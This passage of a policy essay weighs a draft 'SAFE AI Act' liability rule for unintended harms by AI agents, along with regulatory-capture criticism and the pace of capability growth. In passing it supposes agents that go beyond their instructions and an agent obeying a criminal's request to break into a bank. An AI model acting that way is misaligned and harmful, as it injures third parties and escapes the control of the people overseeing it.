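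The SAFE AI Act's liability rule would go furthest towards replacing the theories that lawyers are now testing. Bonta has to prove a public nuisance or deception, but under the draft, a company attacked by an agent could focus on showing that the developer's model did it and that nobody intended it to. The rule would close much of the gap that the Perplexity ruling leaves for agents that go beyond their instructions. It would probably not help families like the Raines, because a person who uses a chatbot is not really a third party.

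The word "unintended" would cause disputes. If a criminal asks an agent to break into a bank and it obeys, the developer can argue that the criminal intended the attack, and the bank would again have to argue negligence. A customer's changes to a model could also have caused the harm, and the law would need a rule for how the developer and the customer share the cost.

Critics of frontier regulation also object that it would benefit the largest companies. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called a November plan by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Amodei's plan also included evaluators inside labs and government power to stop risky training. The objection partly applies to liability too, since a large developer can absorb a judgment that would bankrupt a small one. But the draft's liability rule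 would also expose large developers to claims that they can currently contest on several grounds, so it would not clearly favour them.

A liability rule would still work badly for harms that nobody could compensate. The draft's evaluators and limits on capability growth are meant to prevent such harms, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months. At METR's newer doubling time of 4.24 months, the length of tasks that agents can handle would grow about 19-fold in that time.
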